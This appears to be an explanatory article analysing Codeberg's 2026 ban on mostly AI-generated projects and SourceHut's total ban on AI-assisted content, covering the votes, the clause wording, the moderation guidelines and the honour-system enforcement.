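# Defining and enforcing "mostly AI-generated" under Codeberg's 2026 hosting policy

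## Codeberg, its July 2026 vote and how coding agents work

Codeberg is a website where programmers store free software and work on it together. A non-profit association in Berlin, Codeberg e.V., runs it. In July 2026 the association's members voted to bar projects that mostly consist of code written by generative AI tools. The new rule, § 2 (1) 7 of Codeberg's Terms of Use ("the clause"), gives no measure of "mostly". Programmers who use such tools every day and moderators who receive complaints therefore have to guess whether a project is allowed.

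### Codeberg and its members

Codeberg is what programmers call a forge, a site that hosts source code and provides tools for collaboration, such as lists of reported bugs and a way to propose changes to other people's projects. The best-known forge is GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Codeberg runs on Forgejo, a program that anyone may install on their own server, and Codeberg recommends several other public Forgejo sites as alternatives. A project that has to leave Codeberg can therefore move to a site that works almost the same way.

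Codeberg has always limited what it hosts, and the clause adds one more condition. It accepts free software, meaning software under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it (also called open source or FLOSS), and other free works such as books and artwork. It allows private projects only in support of free software, or for small personal things such as notes and configuration files.

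Donations and membership fees fund Codeberg. In a post about its 2026 budget, it counted 1,691 paying members and stressed that it had no large sponsor or venture capital. Late in 2025 it reported more than 300,000 repositories and 200,000 user accounts, on three servers, with two part-time employees. Volunteers do much of the remaining work. With so few staff, Codeberg will not read every project to find out which ones are mostly AI-generated, however it defines "mostly".

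Under Codeberg's *Bylaws*, the highest body is the general assembly of members, which meets online once a year and whose approval is required for the terms of use. It decides by simple majority, and a tie counts as a rejection. The assembly elects a presidium of five to eight people for two years, and the presidium appoints an executive board of up to three people to handle daily business.

Only active and honorary members of the association can vote. Supporting members may speak and submit requests, and companies can join only as supporting members. Late in 2025 the association had 786 active, 415 supporting and 7 honorary members. Active membership is for people who contribute to free software, and Codeberg asks at least €24 a year for it. Anyone can use the site for free without joining, so the great majority of people with projects on Codeberg cannot vote on its rules.

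### Repositories, commits and automatic tests

A forge stores each project in a repository, which holds the project's files and the history of their changes. Nearly all forges use a program called Git to keep that history. A programmer copies the repository to a computer, edits some files, records the edits as a commit and sends ("pushes") the commit to the forge. Each commit has an author, a date and a short message explaining the change, and anyone can see from it which lines the author added or removed. Some commit messages end with a commit trailer, a structured line that can, for instance, name a co-author.

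Git does not record how code was produced. A function someone typed over an afternoon looks the same in its history as one an AI system generated in ten seconds, unless somebody notes the difference.

Many projects also use CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery), in which a machine automatically builds and tests the software after each change and sometimes prepares a release. A forge's host often runs these jobs on its own machines and pays for them. Projects must apply to use Codeberg's service, and a volunteer decides whether the intended use is appropriate. Owners who want more freedom can connect their own test server.

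### A session with a coding agent

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that writes text and code. A coding agent is an LLM-based tool that edits files, runs commands and makes commits on its own. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used coding agents, and the clause names Claude and Codex.

Suppose the owner of a small blogging program wants to add a like button, an example from Anthropic's user guide *Loop engineering*. The owner opens a terminal (a window for typed commands) in the folder that holds the repository, starts Claude Code and asks for the button in ordinary English. The agent searches the project and reads the files that seem relevant. It writes the new code directly into them, perhaps forty lines across three files, and runs the project's tests. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message, changes the code and tries again.

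Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides this into gathering context, taking action and verifying the results, and notes that the phases blend together. The model reads the request and calls a tool, such as a file search or a test run, then uses the result to choose its next step. Anthropic describes this cycle as repeating until the task is complete. The owner then tries the button and either asks for a change, which starts another round, or is satisfied.

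Codex works similarly. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, the agent has no network access by default, a sandbox typically confines it to the project's folder, and an approval policy, which the user can make more or less strict, determines when it must stop and ask. A second Codex agent can also review the changes before the user commits them. One owner may approve every edit, while another lets the agent run and looks only at the finished program. If the second agent reviews a change, it can go through review without any person having read it.

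The last step is the commit, which the owner either runs or tells the agent to run. Either way, Git normally takes the author's name and e-mail address from the settings on that computer, so the commit appears under the owner's name even if the agent wrote all forty lines. Some agents add a commit trailer that names them as co-author, but the owner can remove it.

Autocomplete does less than an agent. As the programmer types, the editor suggests the rest of the line or the next few lines, and the programmer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. The programmer still decides where each piece of code goes and sees it as it arrives. With an agent, the programmer describes a result and receives a batch of changes, possibly in files they have never opened.

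Vibe coding means having an LLM write software from plain-language requests while reading little or none of the code. Two project owners could ask Claude Code for the same like button and get the same forty lines. If one reads the lines carefully and the other just clicks the button to see whether it works, only the second is vibe coding, even though their commits could be identical. An AI-assisted project is one whose authors used AI tools for any share of the work, so both projects qualify.

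### The amendment and the vote

Codeberg keeps its Terms of Use in a repository, so the proposal was made as a pull request, which is a suggested change to a file with a page for comments. The blogger マリウス, in *I Regret Migrating to Codeberg*, dates the amendment to 29 June 2026. A separate ban on cryptocurrency projects followed on 2 July.

The proposal then went to the annual assembly. A member who described the meeting on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, recalled a short presentation of each proposal and a few minutes for questions. By then the text was final, so members could ask what it meant but not change it.

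After the meeting, each voting member received an e-mail with a link and a personal token. The poll, titled "Disallow vibe-coded projects", asked members whether they agreed to the changes in the pull request, and they could agree, disagree or abstain. According to the e-mail, voting would be completely anonymous because the system would store no voting slips and would only add one to a counter. Voting lasted 14 days and closed on 22 July, according to It's FOSS's *Codeberg Has Drawn a Hard Line on Use of AI*. It must have opened around 8 July, nine days after the date of the amendment.

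Codeberg announced 358 votes for the amendment, 144 against and 14 abstentions, with about half of the active members taking part. The yes votes were 71.3% of the 502 yes and no votes, or 69.4% of all 516 votes cast. The amendment needed only a simple majority, but either share would also have exceeded the two-thirds that the association requires for changing its bylaws. The turnout implies about 1,030 active members, of whom about 35% voted yes, though there is no particular reason to think that the absent half disagreed. In a companion vote, the members approved a statement that Codeberg does not and will not use its users' code or data to train generative AI.

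The poll's title refers to vibe coding, which depends on how much attention the author pays to the code, but the clause depends on how much of the code came from an AI tool. An owner who has an agent write nearly everything and then studies each line is not vibe coding, yet the clause, read literally, covers the project. Some members may have voted against careless software and others against AI-written software in general. An anonymous count with three options cannot separate these groups, so a moderator can learn little from the size of the majority about what members meant by "mostly".

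### Complaints about the procedure

The member on Hacker News found the question session "pretty useless" compared with the pull request's comment page, which allowed structured discussion. The member had asked about server load to find out whether hosting AI-written code was really a problem, but got an answer about bots that scrape the site, and admits to having phrased the question badly. After the result came out, other users asked questions on the comment page. That discussion was soon closed, and anyone with further questions had to go to a chat room.

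This is one person's account, and it also implies that members who knew about the pull request could comment there before the assembly, but they did not have long. Under the bylaws, members should submit requests at least two weeks before the assembly, though the assembly may agree to consider later ones. A text from 29 June looks late for a meeting held before the ballots went out, unless the board already had an earlier version.

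People outside the association complained that Codeberg had not consulted them before the decision. マリウス, who had moved to Codeberg only a few months earlier and writes all code by hand, learned of the change from a banner on the site when it was already settled. マリウス argues that the banner should have gone up while the question was open, with a link to a discussion or at least a poll, but concedes that an assembly vote is more process than most platforms offer.

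Codeberg's history gives this complaint some weight. Codeberg's *Monthly Report January 2022* (2022) describes an earlier rewrite of the terms, which passed by 46 votes to 1. The rewrite drew on a lot of user feedback, which the organisers found hard and time-consuming to collect. In 2025 Codeberg held long discussions with members and the wider community before changing its licensing rules, and it e-mailed all its users about a new privacy policy.

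On the other side, several commenters on Hacker News saw nothing wrong with a community deciding who may use its machines, and one compared Codeberg to a server on the social network Mastodon, which sets its own rules. Anyone who contributes to free software can apply for the right to vote, which costs €24 a year. Being able to apply is a fair answer to people who knew a vote was coming, but a weaker one to people who didn't. The 516 people who voted were about a quarter of one percent of the 200,000 accounts Codeberg had reported the year before, although many of those accounts are surely idle.

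Neither マリウス nor the member on Hacker News argues that the vote broke the bylaws. The drawback of the short procedure was probably practical. Owners who build their projects with Claude Code or Codex had the most reason to ask where "mostly" begins, but most of them could ask only after the wording was fixed.

### When the clause took effect

The clause was almost certainly in force by 23 July 2026, the day after voting closed. Codeberg does not seem to have announced a separate starting date, although it had named one, 2 October, for its 2025 privacy policy. In its post of 23 July, Codeberg calls the change "planned" but also links to the change "added" to the terms. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) reported the same day that the amendment "now prohibits" such projects. A day later Ronacher (2026), in *Codeberg Divides*, wrote that Codeberg had recently changed its terms. Borisov, in *Codeberg Git Hosting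 Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI*, quotes the clause as part of the terms.

The exact day matters less because Codeberg did not plan to act on the change immediately. Greshake Tzovaras and two members of the executive board appointed in 2025, Richter and Zijl, wrote in the post of 23 July that there would be no mass deletion within days and that owners of projects that might no longer be welcome did not need to move right away. The post also lists projects that the change is unlikely to affect, those that Codeberg will probably tolerate and those that might belong elsewhere. It describes these lists as "early, but informal guidelines", and they are so far the only official indication of how moderators will interpret the clause.

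## Codeberg's position: judge each project by its circumstances

Only the first of the clause's two sentences prohibits anything. In the text that Borisov quotes, users must not "share projects that mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools. The second sentence gives the reasons, which are unclear copyright and weak safeguards against harmful code. A moderator who had only this text would need to find out who wrote the code. Under Codeberg's informal guidelines, the same moderator would mostly look at other things, such as whether the project has a community and how much server capacity it uses. Codeberg wants a broad prohibition in its terms and moderators who apply it according to each project's circumstances.

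### The wording of the clause

The clause applies to "projects", so a maintainer who accepts one AI-written patch into a large hand-written program does not break it, and neither does the patch's contributor. But the clause does not define a project. An owner might keep a hand-written program in one repository and forty agent-written plugins for it in another. The two together could be mostly hand-written even though the plugin repository is almost entirely AI-written. Codeberg's post of 23 July refers to "affected repositories", so its moderators will probably judge each repository separately.

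"Mostly" in ordinary English means more than half, but the clause gives no unit for measuring this, such as lines, files or hours of work.

The words "consist of code" exclude some other things that Codeberg hosts, such as a novel that an LLM wrote. The clause is harder to apply to mixed projects. Suppose hand-drawn artwork makes up 70% of a game's files by size, and Claude Code wrote all the code that makes up the other 30%. Under a literal reading, the clause does not cover the game, because the game is mostly artwork. Borisov paraphrases the rule as covering projects "whose code is predominantly generated by AI tools", and on that reading Codeberg would have to remove the game. The members probably meant the second reading, since doubts about copyright and harmful code apply to the code whatever artwork comes with it.

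"Consist" is also in the present tense. If an agent wrote the first version of a program and the owner has since rewritten nearly all of it by hand, the project no longer consists of AI-written code, although its early history does.

The phrase "written by" makes authorship the test. An owner who chose the features, planned the design and told the agent what to do has contributed a lot, but has not written the code in the usual sense. The clause also does not distinguish agents from autocomplete. Someone who accepts autocomplete suggestions for most lines may own a project that a tool mostly wrote, even though they saw every line as it arrived.

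The clause lists Claude and OpenAI Codex only as examples ("services such as"), so it applies equally to other companies' agents and to models that run on the owner's computer. It also applies whether an agent edited the files directly or the owner copied the code from a chat window.

### No exception for reviewed code

As Borisov points out, the clause has no exception for AI-written code that a person has later reviewed. Some readers assumed there was one. Open Source For You's *Codeberg Bans AI-Generated Repositories To Protect Open-Source Commons* (2026) describes a ban on "unreviewed LLM projects" and on code "lacking human oversight", but neither condition is in the clause. The idea may come from Codeberg's post, where it complains about LLM-generated projects "without any meaningful human oversight", or from the title of the poll, which mentioned vibe coding. Even a member of the association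 read the rule this way, writing in *Codeberg new LLM policy*, a discussion on a forum for the programming language Zig, that Codeberg does not forbid responsible use of LLMs. As the clause is worded, an owner may responsibly use an LLM for a quarter of the code but not for nearly all of it.

The clause has no explicit exception for mostly AI-written projects whose owners carefully review all the code. It could be argued that one is implied, because the stated concern about harmful code is a lack of safeguards, and careful review is a safeguard. But the clause describes all mostly AI-written projects as lacking safeguards, rather than covering only those that lack them, and review doesn't address the copyright concern. Moderators may well be lenient with an owner who reviews everything, but that would be at their discretion.

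### The informal guidelines

Codeberg's post of 23 July gives ten examples in three groups. The right-hand column below names the circumstance on which each example turns.

| What Codeberg expects | Kind of project or conduct | Circumstance |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to be affected | Projects with an active community that cares about the software and maintains it | Community |
| Unlikely to be affected | Projects with a significant history from before LLMs | Age |
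| Unlikely to be affected | Maintainers who accepted LLM-generated contributions from others, knowingly or not, in a project that otherwise makes no heavy use of LLMs | Extent of LLM use |
| Discouraged but probably tolerated | Side projects and experiments that use few resources | Resource use |
| Discouraged but probably tolerated | Specialised tools and custom scripts that would hardly find a community even if a person had written them | Likely audience |
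| Possibly no longer welcome | Projects that LLM agents create autonomously | Autonomy |
| Possibly no longer welcome | Projects that people write and maintain with heavy use of LLMs | Extent of LLM use |
| Possibly no longer welcome | Projects whose storage or CI/CD use is far larger than the people involved could have produced by hand | Resource use per person |
| Possibly no longer welcome | Projects closely tied to LLMs, such as LLM-written tools that make LLMs easier to use | Subject |
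| Possibly no longer welcome | Users who send LLM contributions to projects whose own policies forbid them | Conduct |

Only two of the ten concern how much a project relies on LLMs, and even "heavy use" is different from authorship. A programmer might use an LLM heavily, having it explain every error and check every change, yet type all the code. The project would then be entirely hand-written, and the clause would not apply to it.

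The guidelines are sometimes more lenient than the clause. The clause bars a program that agents mostly wrote, even if twenty people maintain it, but Codeberg thinks the change is unlikely to affect a project with an active community. The clause also bars an old project in which agents have replaced most of the original code, but under the guidelines, its history from before LLMs counts in its favour. Codeberg does not say when that period ended or how much history is "significant".

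In other cases the guidelines are stricter than the clause. Before publishing Puu OS, a desktop operating system that comes set up to run language models on the user's own machine, the developer Jarkko Sakkinen asked Codeberg whether the AI policy was a problem. Sakkinen had spent about five months building the system by hand. The clause doesn't prohibit hand-built systems. The answer is less certain under the guidelines because Puu OS is closely tied to LLMs, although Codeberg's own example is of tools that LLMs wrote. The last example in the table is further from the clause because it concerns how users behave towards other people's projects, and it could apply to someone with no project on Codeberg.

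The guidelines can also conflict with each other. If an agent builds a small experiment on its own in one evening, Codeberg will probably tolerate it as a side project that uses few resources, but it may be unwelcome because an autonomous agent created it. A project with an active community is unlikely to be affected, but it may be unwelcome if its maintainers rely on Claude Code for nearly everything. Codeberg does not rank the examples. It acknowledges that some developers now use LLMs extensively and rarely code by hand, and tells them it "can't give an easy answer".

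### Which text binds

Only the clause binds users, because it is part of the Terms of Use. The guidelines are advice from the three people who signed the post, and they hedged nearly every line: a project is "unlikely" to be affected, is "likely to be tolerated in practice" or "might no longer be welcome". If moderators removed an agent-written side project, its owner could not cite the guidelines as a promise, because the clause allows such removals.

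Press reports blurred this distinction. OMG! Ubuntu's *Codeberg members vote to ban AI-generated code* (2026) covers the guidelines' leniency under the heading "exceptions exist". It's FOSS writes that "the line is drawn" at autonomous agents, heavy AI use and disproportionate consumption of resources. Both fairly describe what moderators will probably do, but a project owner who relied on them would be wrong about what the terms permit.

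The clause gives moderators no power over a hand-written project, even if it matches one of the unwelcome examples. If the problem is resource use, they have another basis for acting, because Codeberg reserves the right in its *Frequently Asked Questions* to deny service to projects whose resource use it considers unreasonable. There is no obvious equivalent for a hand-written tool that is merely related to LLMs.

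Codeberg's leadership can probably adjust the clause slightly without another vote. traeai's *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency Projects* reproduces the comment page for the companion ban on cryptocurrency projects, where someone asked for more careful wording. The amendment's author replied that the text could not change because voters had already received it, but that the presidium or the board could make small clarifications afterwards. The author also relied on "the whole spirit of the vote" to interpret a list of examples. If the same practice applies to the AI clause, the board could perhaps explain that "project" means a repository. An exception for reviewed code or a threshold of, say, 80% would be hard to call a small clarification, because either would admit many projects that the voted text excludes.

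Codeberg does not appear to have revised either text since July. On 24 October 2026 the post by Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues was still the newest entry on Codeberg's blog, so after three months Codeberg had not announced a replacement for the "early" guidelines. It could have made a minor edit to the terms without a blog post, but a larger one would normally wait for the next annual assembly, in 2027.

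### The case from collaboration

Codeberg describes free software as "a social phenomenon centered on collaboration", which depends on people sharing their work and learning from each other. Even a small tool can start this kind of collaboration. For example, someone might publish a script for renaming photos, a stranger reports a bug, another user fixes it, and a year later the script has three maintainers. Codeberg thinks that LLMs interrupt this process at the start, because a person who needs such a script can now have an LLM write a new one in minutes instead of finding and improving the existing one. The amount of public code grows, but nobody maintains most of the new code.

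Codeberg also expects the problem to make itself worse. Maintainers spend more time on careless LLM-generated contributions, many of them well-meant, and grow suspicious of the people who send them. According to Codeberg, people who put real effort into analysing a problem are now falsely accused of using an LLM. Others tell their LLMs to avoid the usual giveaways, which makes reviewers even more wary. Working with strangers then takes more effort and is less rewarding, so more people generate programs just for themselves, which leaves less shared software to work on.

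On this view, a host that stores everything is not neutral, because it spends donated money on programs that nobody else will look at and makes the maintained projects harder to find. Codeberg says that sharing the output of a prompt and calling it free software "does not make the world a better place".

The mechanism is plausible, but Codeberg supports it with observations rather than figures. It does not say how many new repositories are single-use software, or whether collaboration on the site has fallen. Programmers also abandoned plenty of hand-written projects before LLMs existed, and the clause does not cover those. Codeberg's best reply is probably that the effort of writing code by hand used to limit how many programs people published and then abandoned, and that coding agents have removed most of that limit.

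This argument supports the guidelines better than it supports the clause. If the goal is software that people improve together, the agent-written program with twenty maintainers serves it and an abandoned hand-written one does not. That explains why Codeberg is willing to overlook authorship when a project has a community, but not why the members put authorship in the terms at all.

### A signal instead of a scan

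Codeberg sees the clause partly as a message to people deciding where to host a project. It describes the change as "a strong signal about our mission" and about the projects it wants to support. Such a message can work without enforcement. Several participants in *Codeberg new LLM policy* expected it to, and one thought that just having the rule would keep away most of the projects it targets. The association member among them doubted that a small team could catch everything, but valued the rule as a stand against putting AI first. Another participant expected little effect, because people who choose Codeberg over GitHub tend to avoid AI anyway.

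The clause also gives moderators something to cite when a project causes trouble. One participant guessed that this was its whole purpose, because Codeberg had found some LLM-written projects overloading its servers and wanted a rule to cite when asking their owners to leave. That is speculation, but it fits the guidelines, which mention resource use twice.

Codeberg ruled out a mass deletion "within days". It also said that its moderators would not begin by drawing up an exhaustive list of repositories to remove, and that it would not spend significant time or resources on scanning content automatically. Instead, the moderators will work out how to apply the clause from cases like those in the guidelines. Codeberg did not rule out later deletions or a modest amount of scanning.

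Codeberg also did not explain how moderators will find the projects they judge. Open Source For You reported that they would rely partly on "community flagging", meaning reports from users, but Codeberg's post does not mention this. It is still a reasonable guess, and the association member on the Zig forum made it too. Because Codeberg does little scanning and has few staff, moderators will mostly see projects that somebody complains about or that show up in the server statistics.

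Codeberg's own premises give it strong reasons not to scan every repository. A scan would take up staff time that Codeberg would rather spend on the site, and someone would have to check each result by hand. It would also lead to false accusations against some people who wrote their code themselves. Codeberg already counts such accusations among the ways LLMs damage trust, so a scan would add to the harm the clause is meant to limit. Waiting for cases to come up would leave many projects that break the clause online, but Codeberg loses little by that if it mainly cares about projects that use a lot of resources or annoy other people.

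### Rules, standards and Codeberg's practice

Lawmakers face a similar choice between precise rules and standards that require judgement. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a precise rule. Drivers know beforehand whether they are breaking it, and an officer with a radar gun can enforce it without judging how well they drive. But a careful driver doing 55 on an empty road breaks the limit, while a reckless one doing 45 in thick fog does not. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard. A judge can use it to decide both cases correctly, but drivers can't be sure what a judge will find reasonable, and two judges may disagree.

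A rule also takes longer to write than a standard, because its author has to foresee the cases, but it then takes less effort to apply each time. Standards therefore suit matters where the cases vary a lot and few of them need a decision, or where circumstances change faster than anyone can rewrite the rule. Codeberg is in roughly this position, because agent-written projects range from a ten-line script to a large program with daily releases, the tools change every few months, and the assembly meets once a year.

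The clause is worded like a rule, with "must not" and a reference to a share of the code, but it sets no exact threshold, and Codeberg applies it as a standard.

Codeberg has judged projects by their circumstances before. In the guidelines it compares the tolerated projects to private repositories, which it discourages but often allows. A version of its *Frequently Asked Questions* that predates the clause let contributors to free software keep up to 100 MB of private content. Codeberg concedes there that this rule is "not the most precise" and that it mostly decides case by case. A heavy contributor may go slightly over the limit, and someone who only reports bugs or translates is also welcome to use the space. A person who contributes nothing and stores commercial projects or media backups can expect Codeberg to "get unhappy". Codeberg is similarly flexible about licences. It tolerates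 some old projects with unsuitable licences and invites owners who want an exemption to send a formal request.

These precedents show that case-by-case judgement can work on a site of Codeberg's size, but the older arrangements had two advantages. Storage has a numerical threshold, so a contributor with 40 MB of private notes knows there is nothing to worry about. Owners also know where to ask, because those who expect to need more than 750 MiB of Git storage must first request it in a public repository, where Codeberg's staff and volunteers decide each request. The clause has no such threshold. An owner could presumably use the same repository to ask whether a project is acceptable, since Codeberg accepts requests there that fit none of its templates, but the guidelines do not suggest it.

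Owners are therefore left unsure whether their projects are allowed. Ronacher, who wants a code host to be predictable above all, objects that the wording leaves the details of the policy to moderators and to a community that is already stricter than the text. Some owners will keep projects off Codeberg that the policy would allow. Sakkinen keeps hand-coded hobby projects on Codeberg and puts plugins for Pi, a coding agent, on GitHub "as the policy instructs", although much of the plugin code is hand-written too. The clause may well have allowed those plugins. Moderators could give owners a better idea of what is allowed by publishing their decisions with reasons, so that the examples gradually come to serve as a definition. Codeberg has said that it will learn from cases, but it has not promised to publish them.

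## SourceHut's position: prohibit all AI-assisted work and rely on honesty

SourceHut, another forge for free software, announced on 27 August 2026 that it prohibits all AI-written code, whereas Codeberg's users have to guess how much is too much. SourceHut trusts its users to comply and will not search for violations, but it will suspend people who lie about using AI.

SourceHut is a company in the Netherlands that charges users according to what they can afford. Its home page advertises "No AI features whatsoever". Users discussed a possible restriction on a mailing list the week before the announcement, but the staff made the decision without a user vote. They gave the usual two weeks' notice, so the rule took effect for new projects on 10 September.

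### What the rule covers

SourceHut's new terms prohibit "original content written with or which facilitates the use of LLMs" or other generative AI. "Content" includes artwork, bug reports and e-mails as well as code. Codeberg's clause covers code "written by" AI tools, whereas SourceHut's rule covers anything written with their help. An owner who writes 10,000 lines by hand and has Claude Code add one test breaks SourceHut's rule but is far from breaking Codeberg's.

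SourceHut's clause about facilitating LLM use concerns what a program does, regardless of how its author wrote it. SourceHut does not want software that has generative AI features or directly enables the use of generative AI. Sakkinen's Puu OS is hand-built, but it would almost certainly break the rule because running language models is one of its features.

The word "original" lets users keep copies of work from elsewhere. SourceHut's example is the Linux kernel, whose developers accept AI-assisted code. A contributor may keep a personal copy of the kernel on SourceHut and prepare patches there, even though the kernel contains other people's AI-assisted code. A group that maintains one part of the kernel may also host its code and mailing lists there if its LLM policy matches SourceHut's. But Linux as a whole could not use SourceHut as its main host. An AI-assisted file may therefore be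 allowed in a mirror but not in a new project.

SourceHut discourages private use of LLMs but allows it. A programmer may ask an LLM questions, or have it review finished work and look for security holes, as long as the programmer writes the code without it. SourceHut will consider possible violations case by case and may make exceptions, though it gives no examples.

### Existing projects

SourceHut will not punish past AI use. An existing project may stay if it adopts a policy for future work that fits the new terms. For example, a program that Claude Code wrote entirely in July can remain if its owner writes all later changes by hand. A program started in October cannot contain any AI-written functions. The amount of AI-written code in a repository therefore doesn't show whether the project complies unless we also know when the code was written.

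Owners who want to keep using AI have to leave. SourceHut sets no fixed deadline, but expects them to have a workable plan for moving as soon as possible and offers to help. Its earlier ban on cryptocurrency projects was stricter about timing, giving owners about two months to move, although they too could ask for permission to stay or appeal a removal (DeVault, 2022, *SourceHut terms of service updates, cryptocurrency-related projects to be removed*).

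### SourceHut's reasons

SourceHut argues that vibe-coded projects tend to use unusually large amounts of its resources because they have complicated test setups, large codebases and frequent commits, and that their owners often abandon them afterwards. It gives no figures, but there is some evidence that agents put a heavy load on hosting systems. *This Week in Source Control* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists four companies that, within one fortnight in October, described rebuilding their source control or hosting for coding agents. One of them, Anthropic, went from about 2,500 merges (changes combined into a shared version of the code) a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. That is an AI company's internal codebase, though, so it is weak evidence about a hobbyist's project on SourceHut.

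SourceHut already charges for CI/CD, which should limit waste. It introduced the charge because people were using the service to mine cryptocurrency (DeVault, 2025, *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*).

The same post describes the work caused by LLM crawlers, which are programs that copy web pages in bulk. For months, DeVault spent between 20% and 100% of each week fending them off. *You cannot have our user's data* (DeVault, 2025) reports that SourceHut eventually put Anubis, a program that filters out automated visitors, in front of parts of the site. The August announcement mentions crawlers again, but crawling will presumably continue however SourceHut's users write their code.

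SourceHut says it acted mainly for political and ethical reasons. Its biggest concern is the climate, because it expects planned AI infrastructure to need about as much electricity as India. It also objects that AI companies took open source code without regard for its licences and now charge for what their models produce from it. It believes AI widens inequality and makes programmers worse at solving problems. SourceHut also mentions the dispute over an LLM rewrite of the chardet library.

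SourceHut says it has a policy on AI, but not on every political question its staff care about, because it is an expert on software development and open source. It says it lacks the knowledge to make useful policy about Palestine, for example.

Some of these reasons support reducing AI use rather than eliminating it. Electricity consumption depends on how much AI is used, including in private. An agent that searches a whole repository for security holes may consume more electricity than one that writes a ten-line patch, yet SourceHut allows the search and prohibits the patch.

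An argument about complicity leads more directly to a total ban. *A Call for Social Play* (2026), the anti-AI policy of another free software project, Librecast, compares using an LLM to buying a small ivory pendant. The rhinoceros is already dead, but the buyer still funds the trade and makes ivory more acceptable to other people. If every use is an endorsement, as Librecast believes, the share of AI-written code in a project does not matter.

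### Support and objections

SourceHut reports that the mailing-list discussion was civil and that its users broadly favoured restrictions, though some argued against them. It gives no count and does not say which arguments came from users. The main reasons it gives for the rule are harm to open source, the climate and workers. It also acknowledges that LLMs find real bugs, including security bugs, and that many programmers report good results from writing code with them. It concludes that the benefits of vibe coding do not outweigh the harms. That conclusion does not fully justify the rule, which also covers a programmer who has an LLM write one function and checks it thoroughly.

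The Libre News' *Should FOSS allow AI contributions* raises a different objection to banning AI contributions. It argues that contributors already take legal responsibility for the code they submit, and that telling them which tools to use is a much stronger demand. If fascists sponsored a text editor, the article argues, a project could ask contributors not to use it but would not be justified in forbidding it. SourceHut could reply that running an LLM does harm in itself, whereas using the editor does not. That reply is less useful to Librecast, because an argument about endorsement would seem to apply to the editor as well.

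### The honour system

SourceHut will not use automated tools to detect AI-written code or make a special effort to find covert use. It compares this approach to its pricing, where users choose the price they can afford and people in need get free service without being asked for evidence. When SourceHut raised prices for new customers this year, it offered the old minimum price to anyone who could not afford the new ones (*What's cooking Q1 2026*, 2026).

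In both cases, users know something that SourceHut would find hard to check, either their own finances or whether they used an LLM. But code is usually public, so strangers can accuse its owner of using AI, and SourceHut may then have to decide whom to believe. That rarely happens with a discount, because what someone pays is private.

If SourceHut discovers that a user lied to it or misled it about AI, it will stop assuming good faith and suspend the account. It has not said whether pushing AI-assisted code without disclosing it counts as misleading. It also does not discuss an owner who unknowingly accepts a stranger's AI-assisted patch, though a suspension seems unlikely because the owner has not lied.

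SourceHut hopes that the threat of losing an account will influence where people start their projects. Losing one after three years would mean losing access to repositories, bug reports and mailing lists, so someone who plans to use AI has a reason to choose another host from the beginning. The threat is less likely to deter someone who will abandon the project in a month, and SourceHut complains that such projects waste its resources.

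Supporters of such bans don't expect everyone to obey. The blogger cyrneko, who urged two software projects to prohibit AI-assisted contributions, kept hearing that people would submit them anyway. cyrneko answers that a project can choose its own definition without general agreement and take responsibility when it accidentally merges AI-assisted code.

### Why zero suits an honour system

Someone who has used Claude Code on a project on and off for a year may have no idea how much of it Claude wrote, but will know that it wrote some. Ronacher, who couldn't reliably give percentages for many of his recent projects, thinks a stricter rule than "mostly" would probably be better. If Codeberg wants no LLM involvement, he writes, it should say so.

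The AI-written share of a project also changes as people add and delete code. A project that is 45% AI-written could pass half if its owner accepts one large AI-written patch, and deleting old hand-written code might have the same effect. Under SourceHut's rule, the owner only has to decide whether to use an LLM for the next change, without measuring the rest of the project.

A total ban also makes it easier to tell a lie from a mistake. An owner who says that an agent wrote about 40% of the code when the real figure is 60% may just have guessed badly, but one who says "none" after a month of working with Codex is almost certainly lying. A host that punishes dishonesty needs to ask questions that its users can answer, and they can usually say whether they used an LLM.

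This extra certainty mostly affects people who use AI for part of their work. Codeberg's clause already clearly allowed projects made without AI and excluded those written entirely by an agent. SourceHut removes the doubt for people who use some AI by telling them to stop using it for their projects or leave.

### Where zero is still unclear

Free software projects differ in what their AI bans cover. Open Source Says No, a catalogue of these policies, listed 22 projects with bans on 11 November 2026, including the browser engine Servo and the operating system Redox OS. One of them, the C library collection stb, refuses even code that an AI tool has reviewed, which SourceHut allows. The search engine Meilisearch words its ban to cover outside contributions. The *LLM usage policy* of Hare, a programming language DeVault created, also opposes using LLMs to analyse security vulnerabilities.

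SourceHut's rule is hard to apply when someone consults an LLM privately and then publishes code based on its answer. For example, a programmer might ask an LLM how to sort a list of dates, read a four-line answer and type almost the same four lines into the project. SourceHut allows asking the question but prohibits using AI to help produce source code, and this programmer has arguably done both.

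Translation is another difficult case, because a user who writes a bug report in Portuguese and has an LLM translate it into English breaks SourceHut's rule if it is applied literally. Hare anticipates this problem and promises to read contributions generously without requiring good English. SourceHut's announcement does not mention translation, but SourceHut is willing to make exceptions and could make one here.

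The ban on software that facilitates LLM use has no clear cutoff, because almost any programming tool facilitates it to some degree. A plugin that connects a text editor to Claude is clearly unwelcome, but an editor with a general plugin system also makes that connection possible. SourceHut's explanation that it means software which "directly enables" generative AI helps, but users still have to judge how direct the link must be for the ban to apply.

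These uncertainties drove away at least one SourceHut supporter. In *Goodbye SourceHut*, Hårek describes recommending the site for years and using LLMs for routine project work, proofreading and planning migrations. Some of this complied with the new terms, but Hårek did not want to "second-guess where the line is" at every push and left. The honour system worked in the sense that someone who intended to keep using AI left without an investigation. But SourceHut lost an honest user, and nothing in Hårek's account suggests that the projects had caused trouble.

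The rule excludes even an owner who studies and tests every AI-written line. This fits SourceHut's ethical reasons, because careful review doesn't undo the electricity use or resolve the complaint about licences. The rule makes less sense as a way to reduce poor contributions or wasted server time, since a careful owner may cause neither.

### When someone lies

SourceHut still needs evidence to catch someone who lies about using AI, but it needs less than Codeberg would. If a commit from October has a trailer naming Claude as co-author, that commit alone is good evidence of a breach at SourceHut. At Codeberg, it would be weak evidence that a project with a thousand other commits is mostly AI-generated.

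A careful liar can avoid leaving such evidence. When Courtès pointed out an AI-assisted patch for the Hurd, a long-running operating system project, Simon Tournier replied that its contributor had been fully open and asked how many others would not be. SourceHut has chosen not to investigate how many people hide their AI use, so honest AI users have to change how they work or leave SourceHut, while someone who hides it well can probably stay.

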